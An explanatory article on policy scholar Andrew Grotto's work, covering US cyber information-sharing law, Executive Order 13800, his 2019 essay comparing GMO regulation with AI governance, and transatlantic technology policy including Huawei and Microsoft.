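# Andrew Grotto on AI governance, cyber policy and the GMO controversy

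## Cyber policy in the Senate and the White House, to 2017

Andrew J. Grotto is an American lawyer and policy scholar who directs the Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance at Stanford University. Before Stanford, he helped write several of the federal government's main instruments on cybersecurity, first as a Senate aide and then at the White House under Barack Obama and Donald Trump. He later wrote his best-known works on AI, a 2019 essay on genetically modified organisms as a warning for AI governance and a 2021 proposal with Jim Dempsey on disclosing flaws in AI systems. His Stanford profile, *Andrew Grotto*, lists the division of responsibility between government and companies for defending against cyber threats as a particular interest. The three instruments described below each divide that responsibility differently.

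Before working on cybersecurity, Grotto studied the spread of nuclear weapons at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. He then joined the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee and became chairman Dianne Feinstein's lead aide on the intelligence agencies' cyber activities. According to the American Academy in Berlin, where he spoke in 2021, he moved to the Commerce Department in 2013 to advise Secretary Penny Pritzker on technology. Lawfare's *Andrew J. Grotto* dates his time on the National Security Council, the president's security staff, from late 2015 through May 2017. In both jobs he was formally on loan from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but cannot impose them on companies. He moved to Stanford in July 2017. Infosecurity Magazine's *Andrew Grotto* discloses that he also advises technology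 companies, some of which compete with Microsoft.

### The information-sharing bills of 2012 and 2015

Information sharing is the exchange of data about cyber threats between companies and government, usually with legal protection for those who share. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, finance and communications whose failure would do serious harm. An attacker who breaks into one bank will often try the same tools on another, so information about the first attack is valuable to the second bank. But a company may fear that sharing this information will lead to a privacy suit from customers, an antitrust suit for talking to competitors, or difficult questions from its regulator.

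The Senate tried to remove those fears as part of a much larger bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced that July. The bill would also have set up a National Cybersecurity Council to assess risks sector by sector and identify critical cyber infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.3414 CRS Summary* (2012). Grotto led the negotiation and drafting of Title VII, on information sharing.

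According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's section-by-section explanation, that title would let companies monitor their own networks and share "threat indicators" with one another if they used the information only to protect computer systems and made reasonable efforts to safeguard anything that identified a person. The Department of Homeland Security would designate "cybersecurity exchanges" to receive indicators and pass them on in near real time. An exchange could give information to the police only if it seemed to concern a cybersecurity crime, an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a serious threat to children.

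The bill protected a company from lawsuits if it reported information to an exchange, to its own customers (if it sold security services) or to an operator of critical infrastructure. If it told anyone else, it was protected only if the information also reached an exchange within a reasonable time. Good-faith reliance on the law was a complete defence, but a grossly negligent company lost all protection. The Heritage Foundation's paper *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* criticised these protections as too weak, since a plaintiff could always allege bad faith and tie a company up in court for years. The conservative think tank also opposed the bill's wider regulatory scheme. On 14 November 2012 the bill failed in the Senate when a motion to end debate got 51 votes to 47, short of the 60 it needed.

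An altered version of the 2012 bill's information-sharing title became the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Obama signed in December 2015. Grotto's biographies differ slightly on his role. The American Academy in Berlin calls him the principal architect of the 2015 provisions, whereas Stanford University describes his 2012 text as their foundation. Stanford's account fits the dates better, because he had left the Senate two years before the Act passed.

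The 2015 Act lets companies share two kinds of information with other companies or with government. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control, the address of a server that directs malicious software, or a security vulnerability. A "defensive measure" is a technique for stopping the threat. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. The shared information is exempt from public-records laws, and sharing it is exempt from antitrust law.

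The drafters moved towards the critics of 2012 on liability. Congress barred any suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving indicators in accordance with the Act, and told courts to dismiss such suits "promptly". It dropped the good-faith test and the requirement that a company sharing information with another company also send it to an exchange. To receive immunity for sharing with the federal government, a company must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. Congress also specified that the Act creates no duty to share indicators, or to warn others or act on the basis of indicators received.

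### One report, out and back

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a hospital group opens an email attachment, and the security team notices that her computer now contacts an unfamiliar server every ten minutes. The team records the server's address, the email's subject line and a digital fingerprint of the file, all of which are indicators. The email also contains the employee's name and part of a patient's record, which the team deletes because neither would help anyone else recognise the attack.

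The hospital group has already joined Automated Indicator Sharing, the federal system that carries out the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how each participant runs a small server connected to its security equipment, so that machines can exchange indicators without waiting for people. The hospital group's report goes to the department's server, which sends it to the other participants, and a power company's firewall begins to block the address.

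Meanwhile a government analyst recognises the address from a classified operation and knows of four more that the same attackers use. The government can release these without revealing how it learned them. The same system sends them back to the hospital, whose security team searches its records and finds a second infected machine.

Nobody can sue the hospital for sending the indicators, but patients can still sue it over the breach, because the immunity covers monitoring and sharing, not poor security. If the analyst never notices the address, the hospital has no claim under the Act.

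### How well it has worked

The Congressional Research Service notes that the automated system primarily distributes indicators from government agencies, with companies adding theirs voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. Such dependence on a single contributor falls well short of the broad exchange the system's designers intended. Privacy was the main worry in 2015, but recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act.

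Congress itself came to doubt that voluntary reporting would tell the government enough. In 2022 it passed a separate law that requires certain critical infrastructure operators to report incidents and ransom payments. That law covers attacks that have already happened, so it complements the 2015 Act, which is meant to prevent future ones.

The Act's expiry on 30 September 2025 was a rough test of whether its legal protection matters. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that sharing slowed but did not collapse: the security chief of the health sector's sharing centre saw companies less willing to give the government critical information, and firms brought lawyers into more of the discussions. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, was less worried. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck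 in Senate stalemate* (2026), he reported not "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly put off newcomers. The two accounts are compatible. Established members of a sharing group can fall back on habits and contracts, and they could reasonably hope that Congress would backdate any renewal, which it did. The episode therefore probably understates the effect of losing the protection permanently. None of this evidence measures how many attacks were prevented, which would be the most useful thing to know.

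The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In February 2026 Trump signed a retroactive renewal that ran to the end of September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), and a stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The obstacle is a demand largely unrelated to threat data. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

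### The 2016 plan and the 2017 order

The 2015 Act covered the information that companies and the government share with each other, but Grotto's White House work dealt more with the government's own computers, which were in poor shape. In the summer of 2015, officials disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office.

Obama announced the Cybersecurity National Action Plan in February 2016. Stanford University credits Grotto with a key role in shaping the plan and driving its implementation. It consisted mostly of spending and management changes. Obama asked Congress for $19 billion for cybersecurity in the 2017 budget, over a third more than the year before, including a $3.1 billion fund to replace old systems that agencies could no longer defend. He created the post of federal chief information security officer and a commission of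 outside experts to recommend measures for the following decade. The plan relied on persuasion for the private sector, with a campaign to get people to use more than a password and a scheme to test and certify internet-connected devices. Congress did not provide the $3.1 billion, but it created a modernisation fund at the end of 2017 and initially gave it $100 million.

Trump signed Executive Order 13800, "Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Networks and Critical Infrastructure", on 11 May 2017, in Grotto's last month at the White House. Stanford University calls Grotto, who was on loan from NIST, the order's principal architect. Under its first section, the president holds the head of each agency accountable for managing cyber risk, so a cabinet secretary cannot leave the matter to the technology department. Every agency must also use NIST's Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure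 Cybersecurity, a 2014 guide that sorts the work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST had written the framework for companies to adopt voluntarily, but the order made it compulsory for federal agencies.

The order gave this some force by requiring a written record of choices. Within 90 days each agency head had to report which risks the agency had reduced and which it had decided to accept, including known vulnerabilities it had left unfixed. The budget office and the Department of Homeland Security then judged whether those choices together were tolerable for the government as a whole. Their assessment, published in May 2018, found that 71 of 96 agencies had cybersecurity programmes at risk or at high risk, though the order had at least produced a list with a person responsible for each entry.

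The order was gentler on companies and placed no new duty on operators of critical infrastructure. It told agencies to work out how they could support the operators at greatest risk, and it commissioned a study of how openly critical infrastructure companies, especially publicly traded ones, disclose their cyber risk practices.

### What the instruments suggest for AI

Grotto's White House portfolio included the national security side of AI and machine learning, but none of the three instruments is about AI. The lessons below are inferences from the texts and their history and should not be attributed to him.

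The current proposal closest to his Senate work is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Sectors such as health and finance already have such centres, in which member companies pool threat reports. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the creation of one for AI to the homeland security department, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not seem to have launched since. For now, a voluntary playbook from CISA (2025) covers sharing information about incidents and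 vulnerabilities in AI systems.

Whether AI needs its own information-sharing centre depends on the threat. If criminals use AI to write malicious software, the victim still sees server addresses and suspicious files, which the existing centres can handle. IT-ISAC, the industry body that runs the technology sector's centre, argued for using the existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Attacks on AI systems are harder for these centres to handle. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) gives the example of poisoned training data, which corrupts what a model learns and can't be repaired with an ordinary software patch.

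The 2015 Act's definitions matter because a centre is of limited use if its members' lawyers advise them not to share information. The Act does not mention AI, and its definition of a security control concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. That clearly covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It probably doesn't cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to give weapons advice, because nobody has broken in and the system is running normally. Daniel told Roll Call that the current wording could cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted additions for things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. He favoured renewing the Act unchanged for the medium term, to give Congress time to write the additions.

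The government has been creating new forums for sharing threat information faster than it has been providing legal protection for those who would take part. The Department of Homeland Security's new council for critical infrastructure lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In October 2026 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI security with infrastructure operators and AI firms (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The following month the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The cybersecurity agency that runs the existing reporting channels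 has no visible part in the task force, and experts warned that the group could have trouble working with operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The history of the 2012 bill suggests that companies will ask about liability first.

Executive Order 13800 is harder to apply to AI. It made a named official answerable for the risks an agency accepts, which could in principle be done for AI too. A president could also require agencies to follow NIST's AI risk framework, voluntary since 2023, as the order did with NIST's cybersecurity framework. But holding an official answerable works only if the official can act on the risks. An agency head can order staff to patch a server, but when a model bought from a supplier has a flaw, the agency can only switch it off, limit its use or wait for the supplier to fix it.

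## The 2019 essay on genetically modified organisms as a warning for AI

Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* compares AI with the controversy over genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which are plants, animals or microbes whose genes have been changed by genetic engineering. The controversy was mostly about crops. The essay discusses the contrast between the United States, where farmers switched to genetically modified (GM) maize and soybeans within a few years of their release, and Europe, where governments and supermarkets kept most GM food off the shelves. It began as a paper for a UCLA workshop in May 2018 and came out in early 2019 in the AI Pulse collection. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the project, according to UCLA Law (2019).

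The organisers wanted papers on effects of AI that fall between biased hiring software and threats to human survival. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, which introduces the seven papers, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) say they asked contributors to write for policymakers as well as scholars, and to speculate more than usual.

Grotto begins by comparing AI with GM crops. His abstract describes, without naming it, a long-awaited technology that has just reached the market. Its promised benefits are longer lives, better production and less poverty. It was developed with American public money and mostly by American companies. Most scientists and policy elites think its products are safe but accept that some uses raise hard ethical questions, and a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. It has long been a villain in science fiction that policymakers know. All of this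 fits GM crops in the 1990s, and most of it fitted AI in 2019.

According to Parson and colleagues' summary of the essay, Grotto uses the gap between American and European policy on GMOs to draw concrete lessons for governing AI. The comparison resembles a natural experiment, because much the same seeds and scientific evidence were available on both sides of the Atlantic. Differences in risk governance therefore probably explain the gap. Risk governance is the division of responsibility for a technology's risks among government, companies and users, together with the rules that enforce it. The lessons below come from the history and from other writers, not from Grotto.

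The subtitle plays on the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators may restrict a product whose harm is plausible but not yet proved. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. Nobody can recall a gene that has spread into wild plants, so proof of harm may come too late. Critics argue that no company can prove complete safety, and that delay also harms people, such as those who would have eaten better or sprayed their crops less. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) makes this criticism of EU crop law, and points out that breeders who alter plant DNA with radiation have never needed the same authorisation.

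### The same crops in two markets

In the mid-1980s, American agencies disagreed about whether genetic engineering needed special treatment. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted new ways to assess anything made with the technique, while the White House and the agriculture department wanted to judge only the finished product. The White House view largely prevailed in a 1986 framework that relied on existing laws. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed the first GM tomato in 1994, it compared the tomato with conventional ones and found it as safe. Later GM foods did not need a full review merely because of how they were made, and did not need a label.

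By the end of the 1990s, a third of American maize and more than half of American soybeans came from genetically modified seed. But in August 1999 only 33 per cent of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food.

The EU had chosen the other approach in 1990. Under its law, the use of genetic engineering alone triggered a review, and member governments had a say in each approval. Even so, the first GM soybeans were approved without much trouble, and shipments from the United States arrived in 1996, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soybeans.

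The timing was terrible because in March of that year the British government had announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it had given consumers reason to doubt official assurances. Sentience Institute, a research group that published a case study of GM food, quotes a North London woman as saying in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." The group also suggests that GM producers may have been too slow to organise in Europe.

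Public opposition to GMOs rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, according to *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several governments banned crops that the EU had already approved. Campaigners then targeted supermarkets, and all the major chains removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals. The EU approved no more GM crops until 2004, a pause known as the "de facto" moratorium because no law declared it.

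American officials answered with laboratory results. "Sound science must trump passion," said Dan Glickman, the agriculture secretary. His scientific case was good, but it didn't address people's complaint that someone had changed their food without asking them, or their suspicion that regulators would call it safe regardless. The argument also sounded odd coming from a country with its own record of precaution. American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and in 1989 a public scare based on thin evidence drove the chemical Alar out of American apple orchards.

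This record also weakens explanations based on national character. Wohlers (2016) found that differences in tolerance of uncertainty help to explain the rules on GM food in the United States, Canada and the EU. That may well be right, but a lasting cultural trait can't easily explain why the two sides swapped positions within about twenty years. Food scandals and the veto power of individual governments fit the timing better.

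The EU ended the moratorium by writing stricter rules. Under a 2003 regulation, a company that wants to sell a GM food must first get a safety assessment from the European Food Safety Authority. A committee of member governments then evaluates the application before the European Commission decides, as FoodNavigator's *From lab meat to vertical farming* (2019) describes. Food with more than 0.9 per cent GM content in any ingredient needs a label. A companion regulation on traceability requires each business in the supply chain to tell the next one in writing that a product contains GMOs. A biscuit maker therefore has to label biscuits made with oil from GM soybeans, even if no test could find modified DNA in the oil.

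The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Stephan recounts in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* that a WTO panel found against the Europeans on all major issues in 2006, but the standoff continued because the US and EU economies were evenly matched and their differences were deep. The panel faulted the delays and the national bans but did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and a trade court cannot make supermarkets stock food their customers don't want. In 2015 the EU went further and let governments ban the growing of approved crops without scientific grounds, which more than half of them did.

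In 2018 American farmers grew GM crops on more than 70 million hectares, compared with less than 100,000 in Europe, according to *Go mobilize*. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* puts the American area at almost 600 times the EU's, which would imply about 120,000 hectares in the EU, mostly maize in Spain. Europe relies on GMOs more than either figure suggests, because its farmers import large amounts of GM soy as animal feed. Meat from those animals needs no label, so Europeans mainly rejected the GM food they could identify.

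### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between GM crops and AI is who benefits. Seed companies designed their first GM products for farmers, who got easier weed control and fewer insects. Shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same and was perhaps slightly cheaper, so even a small suspected risk was enough reason to refuse it. Sentience Institute found that people have consistently supported medical biotechnology more than food biotechnology, which fits this explanation because patients can see the benefit of a new drug. People who use a chatbot to write a letter can also see the benefit to themselves.

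Not all AI is like this, however. When an employer uses software to screen job applications, the employer saves time while the applicant risks being wrongly rejected, possibly without knowing that software was involved. The applicant is in much the same position as the European shopper of 1996. The GMO comparison is a much better guide to systems that organisations use on people than to those people choose for themselves. It suggests that companies should disclose such systems before a journalist does, and give the people affected some benefit or some way to object.

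The scientific position also differs. Decades of assessments have found no new hazards from conventional genetic modification, according to Verfassungsblog, so one can reasonably regard much of the European reaction as an expensive mistake. No comparable body of evidence exists for advanced AI, and many of the warnings come from people who build it. Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that genetic engineers broadly agreed that their work carried meaningful risks, even when they disagreed about what to do, whereas AI researchers have no such consensus. Anyone who uses the GMO story to argue against precaution in AI has to show separately that the AI in question is safe.

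The GMO case is a warning about the harm precaution can do when the rules don't adapt. Bringing a new GM trait to market came to cost more than $100 million, which pushed out universities and small firms. In 2019 four crops (maize, soy, cotton and canola) accounted for over 98 per cent of the world's GM area. Many opponents of GMOs had feared corporate control of food, but the expense of approval helped large corporations dominate the field.

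The problem is harder for AI because the technology changes faster. An approved maize variety keeps the same inserted gene year after year, so its safety file stays relevant. A company can change an AI model several times in a year, and its customers can use it in ways nobody tested. Parson and colleagues identify three further difficulties: AI has fuzzy boundaries, it transforms other technologies, and even experts struggle to explain how some systems work. Legal definitions can fail even for something as tangible as a plant. The EU wrote its GMO rules for plants with foreign DNA, but gene editing later let breeders make small changes that no test can reliably distinguish from natural mutations.

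The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", where a legal term no longer matches what lawmakers cared about. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by writing rules about uses. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), the bioethicist Alta Charo described how regulators of genome editing deal with its applications rather than the technology itself. That approach works well for a hiring tool but less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list its uses in advance.

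The comparison still has some value despite these differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and concluded that an imperfect analogy can still warn policymakers about approaches that failed. The danger is in relying on a single analogy. The Institute for Law & AI recommends asking which features of AI a comparison hides and which other comparisons were available. Early debates over nanotechnology drew heavily on both GMOs and asbestos, which suggest opposite answers about whether public alarm is justified.

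### A model for protesters

People who want to pause AI development can read the same history as a success. *Go mobilize* makes this case, drawing on 70 to 80 hours of research into GM history and a survey of six historians. Its author, who discloses having joined several AI protests, points out that the European campaigners beat a rich industry without mass demonstrations or a GM disaster to point to. Small groups got attention with stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep also did much to shift opinion, though neither had any logical connection to GM food.

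The essay is more cautious about whether AI protesters could repeat this. GM campaigners had Green party allies in several governments, while supporters of an AI pause had few political allies in 2023, so the author judged a pause unlikely in the short run. AI developers also seemed less sensitive to lost sales than seed companies had been. Rivalry between the United States and China gives governments a reason to press on with AI that they never had with GM maize. In the protesters' favour, the author thought that AI companies were probably lobbying less than biotech firms had in the 1990s. That judgment is now out of date. By the end of 2025 a single political committee backed by AI investors, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million.

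Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion about a pause by looking at research moratoria rather than crops. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. The pause held because a fairly small community shared a view of the risks. Later calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos ran into disagreements over ethics. Vermeer infers that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, and notes that a 2023 letter called for one but many of its signatories promptly ignored it.

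The GM moratorium complicates this argument. It lasted for years although scientists and governments disagreed about the risks, because a few countries could legally block approvals without anyone else's consent. But it stopped sales in only one market. Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, and the area planted worldwide reached 190 million hectares in 2019. A regional block might be enough for someone worried about chatbots in European schools, but it would do very little about a dangerous system built in California or Beijing, and worry about such systems is the usual reason for wanting a pause.

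The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser draw a different lesson from recombinant DNA. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they argue that Asilomar was only a small part of the story. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, called a public hearing on the experiments. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn to question scientists and hear rival safety proposals, under threat of a complete ban. The city's 1977 ordinance added regular laboratory inspections to the federal rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

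Aidinoff and Kaiser credit public participation with building the trust that made this possible. A single city can't prove that, and the industry might have settled in Cambridge anyway because of its two famous universities. Still, Cambridge residents got to debate the technology before it spread, while European shoppers first heard about GM soybeans when the ships were on their way. The Cambridge case at least shows that strict local rules don't necessarily drive an industry out.

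### Europe's response to AI so far

AI has not met the reception that GM food did. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about a third of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools in 2025. A fifth of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The closest parallel to the national crop bans came in March 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company withdrew ChatGPT there. OpenAI made changes and the service was back within about a month, and no chain of national bans followed.

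The EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, is only partly precautionary. It bans a short list of practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, education and policing, before anyone has proved harm in a particular case. But developers of most high-risk systems can check their own compliance, whereas a GM crop stays off the market until the authorities approve it. Most other AI systems face light duties or none, though developers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025.

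Lawmakers have already delayed the most demanding part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply this month.

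Strict rules on GM food came after the public turned against it, whereas the EU wrote broad rules for AI early and began to relax the timetable before they had fully taken effect. The most likely reason is AI's popularity, since millions of voters now use it. It is too early to rule out a reversal, though. GM soybeans also passed their first European review quietly, and a scandal over AI in a hospital or a benefits office could turn the public against it, as mad cow disease did with GM soybeans.

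The EU has also begun to ease its restrictions on the crops themselves. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted looser rules for plants made with newer techniques such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Plants with only a few small edits will not need GMO authorisation, and only their seeds will need a label. Plants with larger changes will still need authorisation, but with a lighter risk assessment. The rules take effect after a two-year lead-in. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2026), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, argue that the American and European systems have been growing more alike. The United States has moved too, requiring disclosure of "bioengineered" food since 2022.

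In 1992 the federation of European consumers' groups told the Commission that some products could get faster procedures once regulators had gained experience, according to Verfassungsblog. The new exemption came 34 years later, and it excludes plants that resist weedkillers or make their own insecticide, the two traits that made the first GM crops popular with American farmers.

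## Europe, China and dependence on technology suppliers, 2019 to 2026

Grotto returned to the differences between American and European regulation in two works with Martin Schallbruch, a former senior cybersecurity official at Germany's interior ministry. In 2019 they called for the United States and Europe to cooperate on technology in response to China, and in 2021 they compared how American and European law handle cyber risk. Grotto's later commentaries focus more on the American government's dependence on American suppliers, especially Microsoft.

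### The proposed alliance

Grotto and Schallbruch published *The Great Anti-China Tech Alliance* in Foreign Policy in 2019. They saw China, Europe and the United States as competing to shape the rules for digital markets. They admitted that transatlantic relations had reached new lows under Trump, but argued that Europe and the United States still had far more in common with each other than with China on how to develop, use and regulate technology.

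The practical argument for joint EU and US rules is the size of the two markets. If both set the same security standard for internet-connected cameras, a Chinese manufacturer has to meet it or lose both sets of customers. It will probably sell the safer camera elsewhere too, because running two production lines costs money. If the standards differ, the manufacturer can build to whichever is easier to meet, and other countries have no obvious Western model to copy.

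The long dispute over GM food showed that the United States and Europe can share values and still disagree about rules. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Race and the Fate of Transatlantic Relations* finds that the United States puts more emphasis than Europe on the danger of China exporting its authoritarian model. Some European leaders have pursued "digital sovereignty", or control over the technology their countries use, which means relying less on American companies as well as Chinese ones. Stanford FSI's *Heal the Transatlantic Technology Policy Rift to Combat China's Digital Authoritarian Model* criticises this as a failure of democratic unity. It also notes the irony that the two sides seemed to agree about the threat from dominant American technology companies.

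Another objection is that the countries most likely to buy Chinese equipment would be outside the alliance. After the 2020 election, as experts proposed a "Technology 10" of leading democracies, Feldstein's *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* questioned the value of another elite club of wealthy democracies. Mexico, for example, got a loan at 1 per cent interest for its 4G network on condition that it spent 80 per cent of the money with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019). A common standard between the EU and the United States does not give such a country a cheaper way to build a network.

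Governments tried a modest version of the idea with the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which began work in 2021. The council helped coordinate export controls on Russia and discussed standards for AI, but it never produced a common set of rules for technology, and it effectively lapsed after Trump returned to office.

### The risk governance triangle

Grotto's second work with Schallbruch, *Cybersecurity and the risk governance triangle*, came out in the International Cybersecurity Law Review in 2021. The simplest use of the triangle is to put government, companies and users at its corners and ask which of them has to deal with a given risk and which suffers if nobody does.

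American policy has mostly left companies to manage their own cyber risk, with voluntary guides and legal protection for those that share information. The EU relies more on legal duties. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will make manufacturers of connected products meet security requirements from December 2027. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, finds that the two sides also differ in how they assess cyber risks, what they require in incident reports and which networks they use to share information. It considers these differences a growing security risk. A bank that operates in both places may have to prepare two different reports on an attack while still trying to stop it.

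In *Achieving Cyber Risk Resilience*, a report he co-edited for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Grotto stresses the trade-offs in cyber policy and the practical limits on what governments can administer. Stricter law is not always better, since a duty on manufacturers achieves little if the regulator has nobody who can inspect their software.

### Chinese equipment in a 5G network

The choice of equipment for a 5G mobile network illustrates the triangle. In 2019, a German operator could buy good, cheap equipment from Huawei. It had good reason to compare prices and reliability, but most of the harm would fall on others if China used the equipment to spy on German officials or shut down the network in a crisis. It also had no intelligence service to tell it how likely that was. Its customers knew even less, since a phone doesn't show who made the network's antennas. Only the government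 had both the information and the incentive to consider the threat from a foreign state.

Inspecting the equipment would help only up to a point. RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that trust without verification is unwise and that verification so complete that the buyer needs no trust is unworkable, so buyers have to settle for a good enough mixture of the two. Britain had tried harder than most countries to verify Huawei's code, which a laboratory examined under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the laboratory's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, though British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. This supports Chatham House's point that poor product quality was itself a cyber risk and had received too little attention.

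The US Congress ordered carriers that receive federal subsidies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and in 2020 it set aside $1.9 billion to compensate smaller ones. This was far too little, and Congress authorised about $3 billion more in 2024. Germany instead passed a law in 2021 that required suppliers of critical components to declare that they were trustworthy and allowed the interior ministry to ban particular components. In 2024 the main operators agreed with the ministry to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace Chinese management software in the rest of those networks by the end of 2029. Huawei replied that nobody had produced specific evidence that its technology was a security risk.

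The American approach was faster but put more of the cost on taxpayers. The German approach gave operators time to spread the expense but left the equipment running for years after the government had begun to doubt it. Which is better depends on how soon one expects a crisis with China.

Neither approach deals with attacks through other companies' equipment. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese espionage campaign known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the country's largest telecoms companies, which used little or no Huawei equipment. The hackers exploited known vulnerabilities in Western products, including Cisco routers. Banning Huawei may still have been right, because a supplier under Beijing's authority could give the Chinese state access without any break-in, but carriers still had to secure the rest of their networks. Federal officials also relied on the third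 corner of the triangle when they advised senior government and political figures to use encrypted messaging apps.

### Microsoft and the federal government

Many Europeans now worry about American suppliers for some of the same reasons. *The Eurostack of digital health cybersecurity* (2026) describes a close relationship between the second Trump administration and the large American technology companies as a security problem for European health systems. It cites American claims of a right to access data stored in Europe and threats of tariffs against countries that regulate American technology firms. The worry became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court.

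Grotto objects to Microsoft because he thinks it faces too little competition to push it to make its products secure, not because of its nationality. In a 2024 interview with The Register, a technology news site, he called Microsoft's security failures a national security issue. Mezha's *Former White House cyber policy director believes Microsoft failures could threaten US* (2024) reports his estimate that the company has 85 per cent of the federal software market. That figure is plausible for office software such as email and word processing, but hardly for all the software the government runs.

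His main example is logging, the automatic record of who did what on a system. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program. Agencies needed logs to find out whether the hackers had got into their systems, but Microsoft sold the more detailed ones in a premium package. Schneier reports in *Microsoft and Security Incentives* that Grotto complained that Microsoft had to be "dragged kicking and screaming" into providing logging to the government by default. Grotto wanted the government to encourage competition and publicise the company's mistakes, because companies respond most directly to market incentives.

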